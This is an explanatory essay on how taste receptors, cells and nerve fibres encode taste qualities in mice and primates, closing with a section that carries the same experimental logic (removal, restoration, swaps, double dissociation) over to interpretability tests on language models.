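The tastes can share an enzyme and remain separate because each cell has its own supply of it. A defect in PLCβ2 would block every taste that relies on it, but working PLCβ2 in a bitter cell passes on a signal only when a bitter receptor in that cell has responded.

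The repair did not separate sweet from umami, because both stayed missing. Zhang and colleagues would have had to restore the enzyme in only sweet cells or only umami cells to do that. They also could not tell whether sour and salty have their own cells or share cells with the other tastes without interfering with them. Yarmolinsky and colleagues describe a later experiment that settled this for sour. Researchers killed the sour cells by making them produce diphtheria toxin. The mice stopped responding to acids but responded normally to the other four tastes.

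### Moving a receptor to another cell

Knockout and repair experiments do not show whether a signal is sweet or bitter because of the substance, the receptor that binds it or the cell that contains the receptor. In ordinary mice these three always occur together, so Zuker and Ryba's laboratories put receptors into cells that do not normally contain them.

One of the two receptors was a modified opioid receptor that responds to spiradoline, a synthetic opiate that mice normally can't taste. The other was a human bitter receptor, TAS2R16. Weitzman writes in *Bitter taste* that it responds to a group of plant compounds that includes salicin, a painkiller from willow bark. The laboratories tested the mice with a related compound that ordinary mice barely notice.

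| Substance | Receptor added | In sweet cells | In bitter cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiradoline | modified opioid receptor | mice sought it | mice avoided it |
| Relative of salicin | human bitter receptor | mice sought it | mice avoided it |

In each row, the substance and the receptor stay the same and only the cell changes. The mice's response reverses between the columns, so it must depend on the cell. Sweet and bitter cells pass on their signals in the same way, so the most likely remaining difference is which nerve fibres they connect to. Biologists usually call this the cell's wiring.

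The mice had no chance to learn these responses. The laboratories designed most of the added genes to work only while the mice ate food containing the drug doxycycline. They started this diet three days before the tests, so the receptors were absent while the mice were growing up. Mice that did not eat the drug ignored spiradoline, even at 100 times the concentration that produced strong responses in mice that ate the drug. Yarmolinsky and colleagues predicted that a light receptor in sweet cells would make blue light taste sweet, though nobody had tried it when they wrote.

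The wiring also has to be renewed constantly, because taste cells live for about two weeks on average and each new one must connect to suitable fibres. Yarmolinsky and colleagues considered how this happens to be an open problem.

A related experiment changed the receptor but not the cell. Mice don't taste the sweetener aspartame. When the laboratories gave mice the human version of T1R2, the mice acquired human-like sweet preferences. So the receptor determines which substances activate a sweet cell, and the cell determines how the mouse responds.

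The licking in these experiments shows that mice like a substance, but not that it tastes sweet to them. Umami attracts mice too, so a better test would check whether mice that had learned to avoid sugar also avoided spiradoline. The laboratories also moved receptors only into sweet and bitter cells, which normally produce opposite behaviour. They did not make the harder comparison between sweet and umami cells, where the mouse would approach in both cases.

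### The glutamate responses that remained

Other groups then found that mice without T1R proteins can still respond to glutamate. Robert Margolskee's group bred mice without T1R3. As expected, these mice had no preference for artificial sweeteners, but they still responded to sugars and umami substances, though more weakly, in behaviour and in nerve recordings. The group concluded that taste cells must have other ways of detecting sugars and umami substances.

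Kusuhara, Yoshida and colleagues (2013), in *Taste responses in mice lacking taste receptor subunit T1R1*, found that in mice without T1R1, IMP did not strengthen nerve responses as it normally does. Much of the response to glutamate alone remained, in nerves from both the front and the back of the tongue. They also taught mice to avoid glutamate, and found that drugs that block mGluR receptors weakened the avoidance. This suggests that mGluR receptors help mice recognise the taste.

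*Involvement of multiple taste receptors in umami taste* (2015) describes experiments on mice that lacked mGluR4. Their nerves responded less to glutamate but normally to other tastes. Gurmarin, which blocks T1R3, reduced the remaining glutamate response, as did AIDA, which blocks another group of glutamate receptors. Mice therefore seem to detect glutamate with at least three kinds of receptor.

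Recordings from single cells support the idea of several receptors but also complicate it. In *L-Amino Acids Elicit Diverse Response Patterns in Taste Sensory Cells*, Pal Choudhuri, Delay and Delay (2015) tested cells from the back of the tongue in normal mice and in mice descended from Margolskee's knockouts. They counted a response to a mixture of an amino acid and IMP as synergy if it was larger than the sum of the responses to each alone. The percentages below are shares of all the cells they tested.

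| Response | Normal mice (600 cells) | Mice without T1R3 (154 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate alone | 13% | 10% |
| Synergy between glutamate and IMP | 15% | 6% |
| Synergy between glutamine and IMP | 13% | 1% |
| Synergy between serine and IMP | 10% | 10% |

Without T1R3, cells responded to glutamate alone almost as often as before, while synergy with glutamate became less than half as common. This fits what Kusuhara and colleagues found in nerves. But synergy with serine was just as common as in normal mice, so T1R1 and T1R3 can't be the only proteins that produce it. IMP alone activated many normal taste cells, although it had never activated the receptor in kidney cells. Only 24 of the cells without T1R3 responded to anything, so the percentages in the right-hand column are rough.

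### Why the laboratories disagreed

The stimulus probably explains much of the disagreement. Kurihara reports that Zuker and Ryba's laboratories did not test glutamate alone in their T1R knockouts. Zhang and colleagues, who worked in those laboratories, recorded nerve responses to glutamate with IMP added. In a normal mouse, IMP greatly increases the part of the response that comes from T1R1 and T1R3, so removing either protein removes most of the response, and a small remainder from mGluR receptors is easy to miss. That remainder is a larger share of the total when glutamate is tested alone. Hartley and colleagues report that the synergy between IMP and glutamate was weaker in some recordings from mice without T1R3 and absent in others.

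Mice without T1R proteins can still taste salt, so some of their response to MSG can come from its sodium rather than its glutamate. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues added the sodium blocker amiloride, and Pal Choudhuri and colleagues used the potassium salt of glutamate. But sodium is unlikely to explain all of the remaining responses, because drugs that block glutamate receptors should not weaken a response to salt.

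The behavioural tests differed too. Margolskee's group let mice choose between two bottles and compared how much they drank from each. This takes much longer than five seconds, so smell and the effects of swallowing can influence the result. A mouse could come to prefer glutamate because of how the mouse feels after drinking it, even if the glutamate has little taste. The study with blue light used a short licking test and found no response to MSG in mice that had never had T1R3, which agrees with the results from Zuker and Ryba's laboratories. But the effects of swallowing cannot explain a response in the taste nerve. Perhaps a weak signal reaches the nerve but is not strong enough to change how fast a mouse licks.

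The groups also used separately bred mice and studied different parts of the tongue. Pal Choudhuri and colleagues chose the back partly because it responds strongly to amino acids. The front and back have different mixtures of receptors, so a laboratory that records only from the front could miss a receptor that matters more at the back.

The evidence suggests that mice need T1R1 and T1R3 for most of the synergy and that mGluR receptors add a response to glutamate alone. The synergy is much larger in people than in rodents, and Kurihara argues that it produces most of the umami taste of everyday food. If so, T1R1 and T1R3 may matter even more in people than in mice, but researchers can't test this with knockout experiments in people.

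A second receptor for glutamate does not make umami any less separate from sweet. But Kusuhara and colleagues also found that one taste nerve responded less to sweeteners in mice without T1R1, which is a more serious problem. If T1R1 belonged only to umami, removing it should not have affected sweet. *Taste information derived from T1R-expressing taste cells in mice* (2016) suggests that sweet and umami may not have entirely separate cells in mice. The double dissociation between T1R1 and T1R2 is still good evidence for two ways of detecting food, but the two are less separate from each other than either is from bitter.

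### Why counting receptors does not count tastes

Weitzman reports that by 2002 a search of the human genome had found 24 genes for possible bitter receptors. The present figure is about 25. Bitter still counts as one taste because each bitter cell contains most of these receptors, so the cell sends the same signal whichever one responds.

Zuker and Ryba's laboratories tested this by repeating the PLCβ2 repair with DNA from three different bitter receptor genes. If each bitter cell had only a few kinds of receptor, each repair should have restored the taste of only some bitter substances. All three restored the full range. Yarmolinsky and colleagues also cite behavioural work in which rodents could not tell bitter substances apart. They argue that this suits the purpose of bitter taste, since an animal avoiding a poison has little need to know which one it is.

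Tastes and receptor proteins do not match one to one. Sweet and umami are separate tastes, but their receptors share the protein T1R3. The same pair of proteins can also detect different substances in different species. T1R2 and T1R3 together respond to sugars in humans but to amino acids in fish. One substance can also have two tastes. Saccharin is sweet at low concentrations and partly bitter at high ones, which activate some bitter receptors as well as the sweet one. One kind of cell can also have two detectors. Sour cells detect acids, and they also respond to fizzy drinks using an enzyme, Car4, that turns carbon dioxide into acid. Mice without Car4 respond much less to carbon dioxide but still respond to acids.

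Counting basic tastes by receptor knockouts alone would give too many. *Genetic mutation of Tas2r104/Tas2r105/Tas2r114 cluster leads to a loss of taste perception* describes mice that lacked two bitter receptors at a time, including the main one for the poison cycloheximide. They no longer responded normally to a weak cycloheximide solution, but they responded to sugar, salt, acid and glutamate as other mice did. Zuker and Ryba's laboratories had removed the cycloheximide receptor alone, and those mice still avoided the other bitter substances. Experimenters can therefore remove the ability to detect cycloheximide without removing the ability to detect quinine, yet nobody concludes that the two substances have different basic tastes.

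The same objection applies to the double dissociation between sweet and umami. If mice can lose either one and keep the other, they could have two tastes, or one pleasant taste with two sets of detectors. To decide, researchers have to test whether normal mice can tell sweet from umami. *Taste information derived from T1R-expressing taste cells in mice* reports that mice can, which is the main reason to count them as two tastes.

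## Does a separate receptor mean a separate line to the brain?

Sweet, bitter and umami have different receptors, but the cells with those receptors must pass their signals to nerve fibres. If one fibre collects signals from both sweet cells and salt cells, two tastes that were separate on the tongue share a route to the brain. Some scientists thought the receptor experiments had ruled out such sharing. Bradbury (2004), in *Taste Perception*, reported that the taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk considered the debate over, at least for the tongue and its nerves, and thought the idea of shared fibres was only of historical interest. Recordings from hundreds of nerve cells have since reopened the question.

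### What each view predicts

On the labelled-line view, signals for each taste quality travel to the brain along separate cells and fibres. A sweet fibre receives signals only from sweet cells, and the brain treats any activity in that fibre as sweetness. A single nerve cell should therefore respond to only one taste quality, whatever the concentration. Stronger sugar should make a sweet cell fire faster, but even very strong salt should not make it fire. Stimulating only the sweet cells should also make an animal behave as if it had tasted something sweet.

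On the across-fibre pattern view, the brain identifies a taste from the pattern of activity over many fibres that each respond to several qualities. The firing rate of a single fibre should therefore be ambiguous. Suppose one fibre fires 20 times a second for a weak sugar solution or a strong salt solution. The brain can't tell from this fibre alone which one is on the tongue. If another fibre fires 5 times a second for the sugar and 40 for the salt, the brain can identify the taste from the two rates together.

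Kinnamon and Finger compare this with colour vision. A dim blue light excites mainly the cones in the eye that are sensitive to short wavelengths. A brighter light of the same wavelength also excites the other cones, so the brain has to compare all three kinds to work out the colour. Taste fibres could work in the same way, with each fibre responding most strongly to one taste but also responding to others.

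### The case for labelled lines

Some of the best evidence for labelled lines comes from monkeys and chimpanzees. The physiologist Carl Pfaffmann, who introduced the across-fibre idea, began with cats in the late 1930s and could not sort their fibres into the four accepted tastes. Few responded to sugar, and those that responded to salt or quinine also responded to acids. Hellekant (2024), in *Neuroscience of taste*, blames the choice of animal. Cats can't taste sugar, and the amino acids in meat dominate their sense of taste, so their fibres are a poor guide to human tastes. Pfaffmann recorded from squirrel monkeys in the 1970s and concluded that the labelled-line and across-fibre views were both partly right.

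Hellekant's laboratory recorded from single fibres in marmosets, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees. In rhesus monkeys, 47 fibres from the front of the tongue fell into four groups, which responded best to salty, sour, bitter or sweet substances. Hellekant also tested 20 rhesus fibres, five from each group, with seven substances, each at four concentrations that spanned at least a fourfold range. On average, each group responded more to higher concentrations of its own kind of substance and did not respond to the others. In chimpanzees, the sweet fibres responded almost exclusively to the 12 sweeteners tested.

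Another experiment used miraculin, a berry protein that makes sour food taste sweet to people. In marmosets, it made the sweet fibres respond to acids almost as strongly as to sweet substances, while the sour and bitter fibres responded as before. The marmosets also drank more than twice as much of the sour solutions. The physiologists Smith and Frank had proposed, as a criterion for labelled lines, that switching on one group of fibres must produce one taste quality. Hellekant argues that the miraculin results meet this criterion. But the across-fibre view predicts the same results, because when the sweet fibres also respond to acid, the whole pattern of activity becomes more like the pattern for sugar.

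These recordings give weaker support for a separate umami line. Many of the rhesus monkeys' salt fibres at the front of the tongue also responded to MSG. A few fibres from the back of the tongue responded best to MSG, but they also responded substantially to table salt and acids.

Taste cells also make molecules that help suitable fibres connect to them. Kinnamon and Finger list the guidance proteins SEMA7A for sweet cells and SEMA3A for bitter cells. This helps to explain how new taste cells find the right fibres, which Yarmolinsky and colleagues had considered an open problem. The Zuker Lab, one of the laboratories behind the receptor experiments, describes miswiring mice so that bitter neurons responded to sweet substances, or sweet neurons to bitter ones, and considers the labelled-line view proved. The miswired mice show that connections are normally selective, but a fibre can prefer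 one kind of taste cell and still receive some signals from others.

### The case for patterns

Moving a receptor into a different taste cell changes what a mouse seeks or avoids, but Lemon and Katz (2007), in *The neural processing of taste*, argue that such experiments can't decide between labelled lines and patterns of activity across neurons. If sweet cells produce a characteristic pattern over many broadly responsive neurons, activating a bitter receptor in a sweet cell would produce the same pattern, and the mouse would approach a bitter substance just as it would with labelled lines. The experimenters controlled the signal at the tongue and measured the behaviour, but did not observe how the nerves carried the signal.

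Lemon and Katz also describe recordings from the first taste area in the rat's brainstem. The neurons that responded most strongly to bitter substances responded just as strongly to moderate concentrations of salt. Yet rats like moderately salty water, avoid bitter quinine and do not confuse the two, so the brain must also use information from other neurons. A later study found brainstem neurons that respond selectively to bitter, but most of them received their signals from a nerve at the back of the tongue that seems to matter more for reflexes than for identifying tastes.

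Rats can recognise a taste and respond to it in less than a second, and a single neuron is even less informative over so short a time. Many neurons fire only a few impulses, and the number varies so much between trials that a neuron's responses to different tastes overlap. However, sucrose, table salt, hydrochloric acid and quinine each produced a distinctive set of differences among the firing rates of six neurons. Lemon and Katz caution that nobody knows whether the brain compares firing rates in this way. It may also use the timing of impulses, which the strict forms of both views leave out.

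A defender of labelled lines can reply that the brainstem may combine signals that reached it separately. To test this, researchers had to record from the nerve cells that connect the tongue to the brain.

### Two studies of the same nerve cells

The neurons that serve the front of the tongue and the palate have their cell bodies in the geniculate ganglion, a small cluster enclosed in bone at the base of the skull. In 2015 two laboratories published recordings from this ganglion in anaesthetised mice. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, so each laboratory could watch many of them at once.

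For *The neural representation of taste quality at the periphery*, Barretto, Gillis-Smith and colleagues, including Zuker and Ryba, gave mice sweet, salty, sour, bitter and umami solutions. Of 971 neurons, 661 (68%) responded to only one taste. The paper's main figure leaves out every combination of tastes that fewer than 1% of the neurons responded to. This removes 67 neurons that responded to two or more tastes and raises the single-taste share to 73%.

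The most common combination was bitter and sour, found in 125 neurons. Barretto and colleagues tested whether these neurons received signals from both bitter cells and sour cells. When they silenced the sour cells, they no longer found neurons that responded only to acid, but the bitter-sour neurons still responded to it. A compound that blocks bitter cells then abolished the bitter-sour neurons' responses to both tastes, so the acid must have been activating bitter cells. If we count these neurons as bitter, 81% of the 971 neurons showed no sign of input from more than one kind of taste cell.

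Umami was again an exception. Only 32 of the 109 neurons it activated (29%) responded to umami alone, compared with 69% for salt. Another 32 responded to both sweet and umami. Barretto and colleagues suggest that sweet and umami cells connect to some of the same neurons, and that this partly explains why rodents often treat the two tastes as similar.

Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues (2015), in *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, reached the opposite conclusion. At low concentrations, 28% of 101 neurons responded to two or more tastes. At medium concentrations, 51% of another 155 did. Wu and colleagues also tested 61 neurons at both low and high concentrations, and 42 (69%) responded to more than one taste. Of the 41 neurons that responded at both concentrations, 35 became more broadly responsive at the higher one.

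Sugar tastes sweet whether it is weak or strong, so Wu and colleagues think labelled lines should not respond to more tastes as concentration rises. The extra responses could be noise that the brain ignores. They reply that animals tell tastes apart better at high concentrations. This isn't decisive, because each neuron's response to its preferred taste also grows and could outweigh the noise.

Kinnamon and Finger compared the two data sets and found them more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. Many neurons in Barretto's data responded to several tastes, and most neurons in Wu's data responded to only one when the solutions were weak. The complete counts, including the rare combinations, support this. In Barretto's data, 32% of neurons responded to more than one taste, close to the 28% in Wu's data at low concentrations. Barretto and colleagues emphasised the neurons that fit the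 labelled-line view, while Wu and colleagues emphasised the ones that do not.

The difference from Wu's 51% at medium concentrations is harder to explain. Kinnamon and Finger describe Barretto's solutions as relatively weak, while Wu and colleagues describe them as at least as strong as their own medium ones. Each description is right for only some of the substances, as these concentrations in millimoles per litre show.

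| Substance | Barretto and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, low | Wu and colleagues, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 60 | 60 | 250 |
| Glutamate, with IMP | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Sucrose | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Citric acid | 50 | 3 | 10 |
| Quinine | 5 | 0 or 0.1 | 0.3 |

Wu and colleagues mixed the quinine with cycloheximide, another bitter substance. Barretto's salt and glutamate solutions were weak, but the acid was five times as strong as Wu's medium solution. The stronger acid may be why so many of Barretto's neurons responded to both bitter and sour. Wu and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as different strains of mice. They also kept each solution on the tongue for five seconds, while Barretto's group kept it there for two, and they suspect that Barretto's solutions did not reach the whole tongue and palate at full strength.

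### Measuring how broadly a neuron responds

A count of broadly responsive neurons treats a neuron with one strong and one barely detectable response in the same way as a neuron with two equal responses. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated a breadth-of-tuning index, also called entropy:

H = −K Σ p log p

Here p is one taste's share of the neuron's total response. The sum covers all the tastes, and a taste with a share of 0 adds nothing. K scales the maximum of H to 1. With five tastes and logarithms to base 10, K is 1/log 5, or about 1.43. H is 0 for a neuron that responds to one taste and 1 for a neuron that responds equally to all five.

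Suppose a neuron's shares are 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. The largest share contributes 0.9 × log 0.9, or about −0.0412, and each of the small shares contributes 0.05 × log 0.05, or about −0.0651. The total is −0.1714, and multiplying by −1.43 gives an H of about 0.25. If the shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the total is log 0.5, or −0.301, and H is about 0.43. By this measure, the neuron with one strong and two weak responses is narrower than the neuron with two equal responses.

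In Wu's recordings, average H rose from 0.12 at low concentrations to 0.23 at medium ones. The neurons that responded to only one taste contributed 0 to these averages, so the others must have averaged about 0.43 at low concentrations and 0.45 at medium ones, both close to the value for a neuron that responds equally to two tastes. The medium solutions seem to have made more neurons respond to multiple tastes, but the typical neuron that did so was not much more broadly tuned.

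The index does not show which tastes a neuron combines. H is 0.43 for a neuron that responds equally to sweet and umami, and also for one that responds equally to sweet and bitter. But only the first neuron could signal to a mouse that food is worth swallowing.

### Five groups, six groups or three categories?

In *Narrowly and Broadly Tuned Peripheral Gustatory Neurons*, Huang and Krimm (2026) recorded from 280 neurons in the geniculate ganglion of mice, mostly using taste stimuli at concentrations that produce about half the maximum response. Of these neurons, 131 (47%) responded to just one of the five tastes and 149 (53%) responded to more than one. Of those 149, 94 responded to two tastes, 43 to three, and 12 to four or five.

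The combinations were not random. Sucrose and umami were the most common pair. Only two neurons responded to just citric acid and sucrose, and none responded to just bitter and umami.

Huang and Krimm then sorted the neurons with hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the most similar neurons into groups and then joins similar groups. With five stimuli they found five groups, which might suggest one type of neuron for each basic taste. They had also tested 150 neurons with two more substances, ammonium chloride and sodium acetate, and the same analysis of all seven stimuli gave six groups. Ammonium chloride had its own group, while sodium acetate shared one with table salt.

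So the number of groups depends partly on which substances the experimenters choose, as Erickson had warned with the example of testing hearing with only four tones. But the two numbers aren't always equal, because including sodium acetate produced no new group. Finding five groups of neurons in an experiment with five stimuli is therefore weak evidence for exactly five basic tastes.

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the few dimensions along which the neurons' responses vary most. Two dimensions captured 62% of the variation with seven stimuli, and the stimuli fell into three categories:

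- aversive: bitter substances, citric acid and ammonium chloride
- appetitive: sucrose and umami
- sodium: table salt and sodium acetate

Five stimuli gave the same three categories, but table salt was then the only stimulus in the sodium category. Wu and colleagues had found little separation between the tastes mice like and those they avoid, so other laboratories need to test the categories with more substances.

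Huang and Krimm divide the neurons by these categories. Besides the 47% that responded to one taste, 13% responded to several tastes within a single category. They think these two groups together signal what kind of food is in the mouse's mouth. The remaining 40% responded to tastes from different categories, and Huang and Krimm propose that these neurons carry other information, such as how strong a taste is or what it is mixed with.

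Their evidence for this role comes from mixtures. When a mouse tasted citric acid and sucrose together, the neurons usually responded less than the sum of their responses to each substance alone. This shortfall was larger in the 19 neurons that responded to both substances than in the 82 that responded to only one. It remained when they reduced the sucrose, so it probably didn't occur just because the neurons had reached their maximum response. Barretto and colleagues had found that responses to mixtures were roughly the sum of the separate responses, but they did not test sour with sweet. The shortfall also doesn't show that the brain uses these neurons to recognise mixtures.

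Huang and Krimm repeated the experiment in mice that lacked the taste cells for sweet, umami and most bitter responses. The response to citric acid with sucrose was then closer to the sum of the responses to each alone. This suggests that in normal mice some neurons receive signals from both sweet and sour cells, which a strict labelled-line view rules out. Shared connections can't explain every broad neuron, though. In the altered mice, 29% of neurons still responded across categories, and Huang and Krimm point out that some of the remaining taste cells themselves respond to several tastes.

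The three categories fit some of the behaviour of mice. Mice easily learn to tell sucrose from quinine, citric acid or table salt, but they distinguish quinine from citric acid, which are both in the aversive category, only slightly better than chance. However, mice can also tell sweet from umami, which are both in the appetitive category, so the nerve must carry more information than the category alone.

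Laboratories also disagree about how many neurons respond to umami. In Huang and Krimm's recordings 36% did, compared with 11% in Barretto's, and another laboratory found no response in this ganglion. Huang and Krimm used MSG, which contains sodium, so they subtracted the estimated response to sodium. Blocking the sodium response with a drug gave a similar result. They have no explanation for why the other laboratory found no umami response.

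Fat makes it even harder to link each receptor to its own line. Kinnamon and Finger describe mouse nerve fibres that respond to linoleic acid, a fatty acid. Some of these fibres also respond to glutamate, and mice that learn to recognise linoleic acid confuse it with glutamate. Even if taste cells have a receptor for fat, its signals may travel along some of the same fibres as umami signals.

### Is there a map of tastes in the cortex?

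Labelled lines could continue to the cortex. In *A Gustotopic Map of Taste Qualities in the Mammalian Brain* (2011), Chen, Gabitto and colleagues reported that sweet, bitter, umami and salty each activate a separate field in the taste cortex of mice. These fields became known as "hot spots".

Researchers then changed the activity in the fields. *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* reports that manipulating the sweet and bitter fields directly controlled what mice perceived and did. According to the review *The Insula and Taste Learning*, the researchers used light to activate the neurons. Mice came to avoid the place where their bitter field had been stimulated and to prefer the place where their sweet field had been stimulated. When mice were deciding whether to drink, stimulating a field could override the taste of the liquid in their mouths.

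The same review suggests that the light may also have affected regions that handle pleasure or signals from internal organs. As with the moved receptors, comparing sweet with umami would be a better test, because mice like both tastes.

Other researchers could not find the hot spots. Ke Chen, Joshua Kogan and Alfredo Fontanini recorded from awake, behaving mice. Akst's *Neurons for Taste Loosely Distributed in Mouse Gustatory Cortex* reports that the neurons that responded to sugar, salt, citric acid and quinine did not cluster in distinct places, and Neuroscience News' *Re-Mapping Taste in the Brain* reports that the groups for different tastes overlapped. Staszko, Boughter and Fletcher reviewed research on the taste cortex and found that imaging studies conflict over whether it contains a map of taste qualities.

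Part of the difficulty is that cortical neurons respond to more than taste quality. In awake rodents, most taste neurons in the cortex respond to several tastes, and *Cortical Hub for Flavor Sensation in Rodents* describes how their activity changes over time. For about the first quarter of a second, it reflects only that something is on the tongue. Over the next half second it reflects which taste is present, and after that how much the animal likes it. A map that combines these periods could show where the cortex represents liking rather than taste quality.

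*Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions* (2026) reports that mice readily drank a weak quinine solution but refused one about 33 times as strong. Activity in the gustatory cortex was similar for the liquids the mice drank and different for those they avoided. The researchers could not predict from taste quality alone which liquids the mice would drink.

Brain scans of people also show distinct patterns for different tastes, but no place that consistently responds most to one taste. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct representations of basic taste qualities in human gustatory cortex*, scanned 20 people while they tasted sweet, salty, sour and bitter solutions of matched strength. They first analyzed each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) separately. Individual people had active spots for each taste, but the locations varied from person to person.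 *Taste quality representation in the human brain* used a stronger scanner and likewise found no region that consistently responded most to sweet, salty or sour.

Chikazoe and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the pattern of activity in the voxels within 4 millimetres of each point. This is the same kind of tool as the linear probes that researchers use on language models. In parts of the insula, the classifier could distinguish all four tastes, though it made many errors. On one person's map, a point counted as distinguishing a taste if the classifier averaged more than about 59% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

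Activity patterns were more alike when two solutions had the same taste, but not when people found them equally pleasant, so the patterns did not simply reflect how much people liked each solution. In a second experiment with 11 people, Chikazoe and colleagues used two sweet and two bitter substances. Within a given person, voxels that responded to one bitter substance also tended to respond to the other, and the same was true of the sweet substances. The patterns therefore seem to depend on taste quality and not the particular chemical. Neither experiment included umami.

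These results leave open whether human taste neurons are broadly responsive. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so a mix of neurons narrowly tuned to sweet and others narrowly tuned to salt would also produce overlapping patterns. Scans at this scale can show that the cortex distinguishes tastes, but not whether it uses labelled lines to do so.

### Separate detection and disputed transmission

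Separate detection is settled for most taste qualities. The main doubts concern strong salt, and sweet and umami, which are less clearly separate in mice.

Researchers have not settled whether each taste reaches the brain through its own neurons. Every large recording from the mouse ganglion has found many neurons that respond to one taste and many that respond to several, so neither view is right in its strict form. This overlap doesn't reduce the number of basic tastes, because two tastes can share neurons and still be easy to tell apart if they produce different patterns of activity.

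Smith and Frank proposed another test of how much the shared neurons matter. If each taste has its own line, blocking one group of fibres should remove one taste and no other. Kinnamon and Finger describe a similar experiment, in which researchers disabled genes that seemed to mark different groups of neurons in the ganglion. Mice without one gene stopped responding normally to umami, and the loss of two others affected responses to bitter and salty. But the genes are also active in the brain, including its taste areas, so the damage may have occurred there. A later analysis also did not find that the genes marked separate groups of neurons. A better test would silence only the umami neurons in the ganglion of an adult mouse and check whether the mouse could still taste sugar.

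## What would the same test be in a learned model?

The taste researchers used four kinds of experiment. They recorded what a cell responds to, removed a protein, put one back and moved a receptor into a different cell. Each has a counterpart in a neural network, where researchers change activations instead of genes.

| Part of the test | In mice | In a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Selective response | A taste cell responds to one taste quality | A probe or dictionary item responds to one concept |
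| Removal | Mice without T1R1 lose umami and keep sweet | Ablating a direction costs one concept and spares the other |
| Selective restoration | Returning an enzyme to bitter cells brings back only bitter | Putting back one component of a disabled model brings back only one concept |
| Swap | Mice seek a substance if its receptor is in their sweet cells | The output follows a feature value taken from another input |

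### Politeness and formality

Suppose a language model completes half-written emails in the style of their openings. Polite emails are often formal, so "politeness" and "formality" could be two names for one feature. But an email can also be polite and informal ("Thanks so much, you're a star") or rude and formal ("You have failed to reply and I do not intend to ask again"). Researchers could collect openings with all four combinations. They could count a completion as polite if it contains "please" or thanks, and as formal if it uses "do not" rather than "don't". Suppose that after polite, formal openings, 90% of completions are polite and 90% are formal.

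To test for a selective response, researchers train a linear probe to detect politeness, using equal numbers of polite formal, polite informal, rude formal and rude informal texts. If they used only polite formal emails and rude informal ones, the probe could succeed by detecting formality. If the model has two features, the probe should give the informal thank-you note a high score and the rude letter a low one. The score should stay low even when a rude letter is extremely formal. Many taste neurons failed the equivalent check because they responded to more tastes at higher concentrations. If the model has only one feature, the probe can't reliably tell the thank-you note from the rude letter.

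Researchers have to intervene on a feature to show that the model uses it. A selective probe for the feature is not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point even about methods that can recover a feature uniquely.

They can start by removing the part of the activation that lies along the politeness direction. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

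h − (h·v)v,

where h·v is the dot product. If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Removal subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0. If there are two features, removing politeness might leave 20% of completions polite and 88% formal, while removing formality might leave 87% polite and 15% formal. If there is one feature, both percentages should fall whichever direction the researchers remove.

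A restoration test starts with a model whose completions are no longer polite or formal. Suppose that skipping one layer has this effect, much as disabling the enzyme PLCβ2 made mice lose sweet, umami and bitter taste together. In most language models, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives, so researchers can put back only the part of the skipped layer's result that lies along the politeness direction. Only politeness should return if the two qualities are separate features, but both should return if they are one.

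Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, and restoring only that component tests whether it is enough without the rest of the layer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that neuroscientists often look for groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, though they debate the value of this approach.

Both tests need a check for general damage. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their knockout mice still had normal numbers of cells with sweet, umami and bitter receptors, so cell death did not explain why they had lost these tastes. For the email model, researchers would check that the completions still make sense.

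A swap uses two emails. Researchers run the model on a polite formal opening, but replace its politeness value with the value from a rude informal one. The new activation is

h + (s − h·v)v,

where s is the value from the other email. If s is −1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.2, −1.4), whose dot product with v is −1. If there are two features, the completion should become rude but stay formal. If there is one, it should become rude and informal. When biologists moved receptors in mice, the animals' response followed the cell and not the substance. Here researchers ask whether the completion follows the swapped value or the words of the opening.

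*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the same two formulas and points out that neither has a strength setting. Removal takes away exactly what is present, and a swap inserts a value that occurred in a real run. Unlike with steering, researchers therefore can't produce an effect by exaggerating the change.

A feature may also need more than one direction. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps several of the rotated dimensions at once. Its score is the share of cases in which the output matches the researchers' prediction.

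*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a swap test that mostly failed. A search for the carried digit in arithmetic with four-digit numbers had found a component, and swapping it should have changed one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. This is evidence that the component does not control the carry, but the model may still represent the carry somewhere the search missed.

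### Why one loss is not enough

In the email example, removing either politeness or formality leaves the other intact. This is a double dissociation, like the one between umami and sweet in mice. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, in research on brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that Teuber wanted to rule out the possibility that one ability is simply more vulnerable than the other.

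Two patients with opposite memory problems provide an example. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted the theory, because he had normal short-term memory but could not form new long-term memories. Another patient, KF, did not fit it, because he could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet his long-term memory for new material was normal. This suggested that information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

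Opposite losses can still come from a single system if the damage differs in severity. Suppose two ablations of the email model give these results:

| Completions | Mild ablation | Severe ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 85% | 10% |
| Formal | 60% | 30% |

The mild ablation reduces formality more than politeness, and the severe one reduces politeness more than formality. But the severe ablation reduces both more than the mild one does. One shared feature could produce these figures if politeness drops little under slight damage and then sharply, while formality declines steadily. The psychologist Tim Shallice therefore required a crossover, in which one ability is higher after the first ablation and the other is higher after the second. The earlier figures meet this requirement, because politeness is higher after removing formality than after removing politeness (87% against 20%), and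 formality is higher after removing politeness than after removing formality (88% against 15%).

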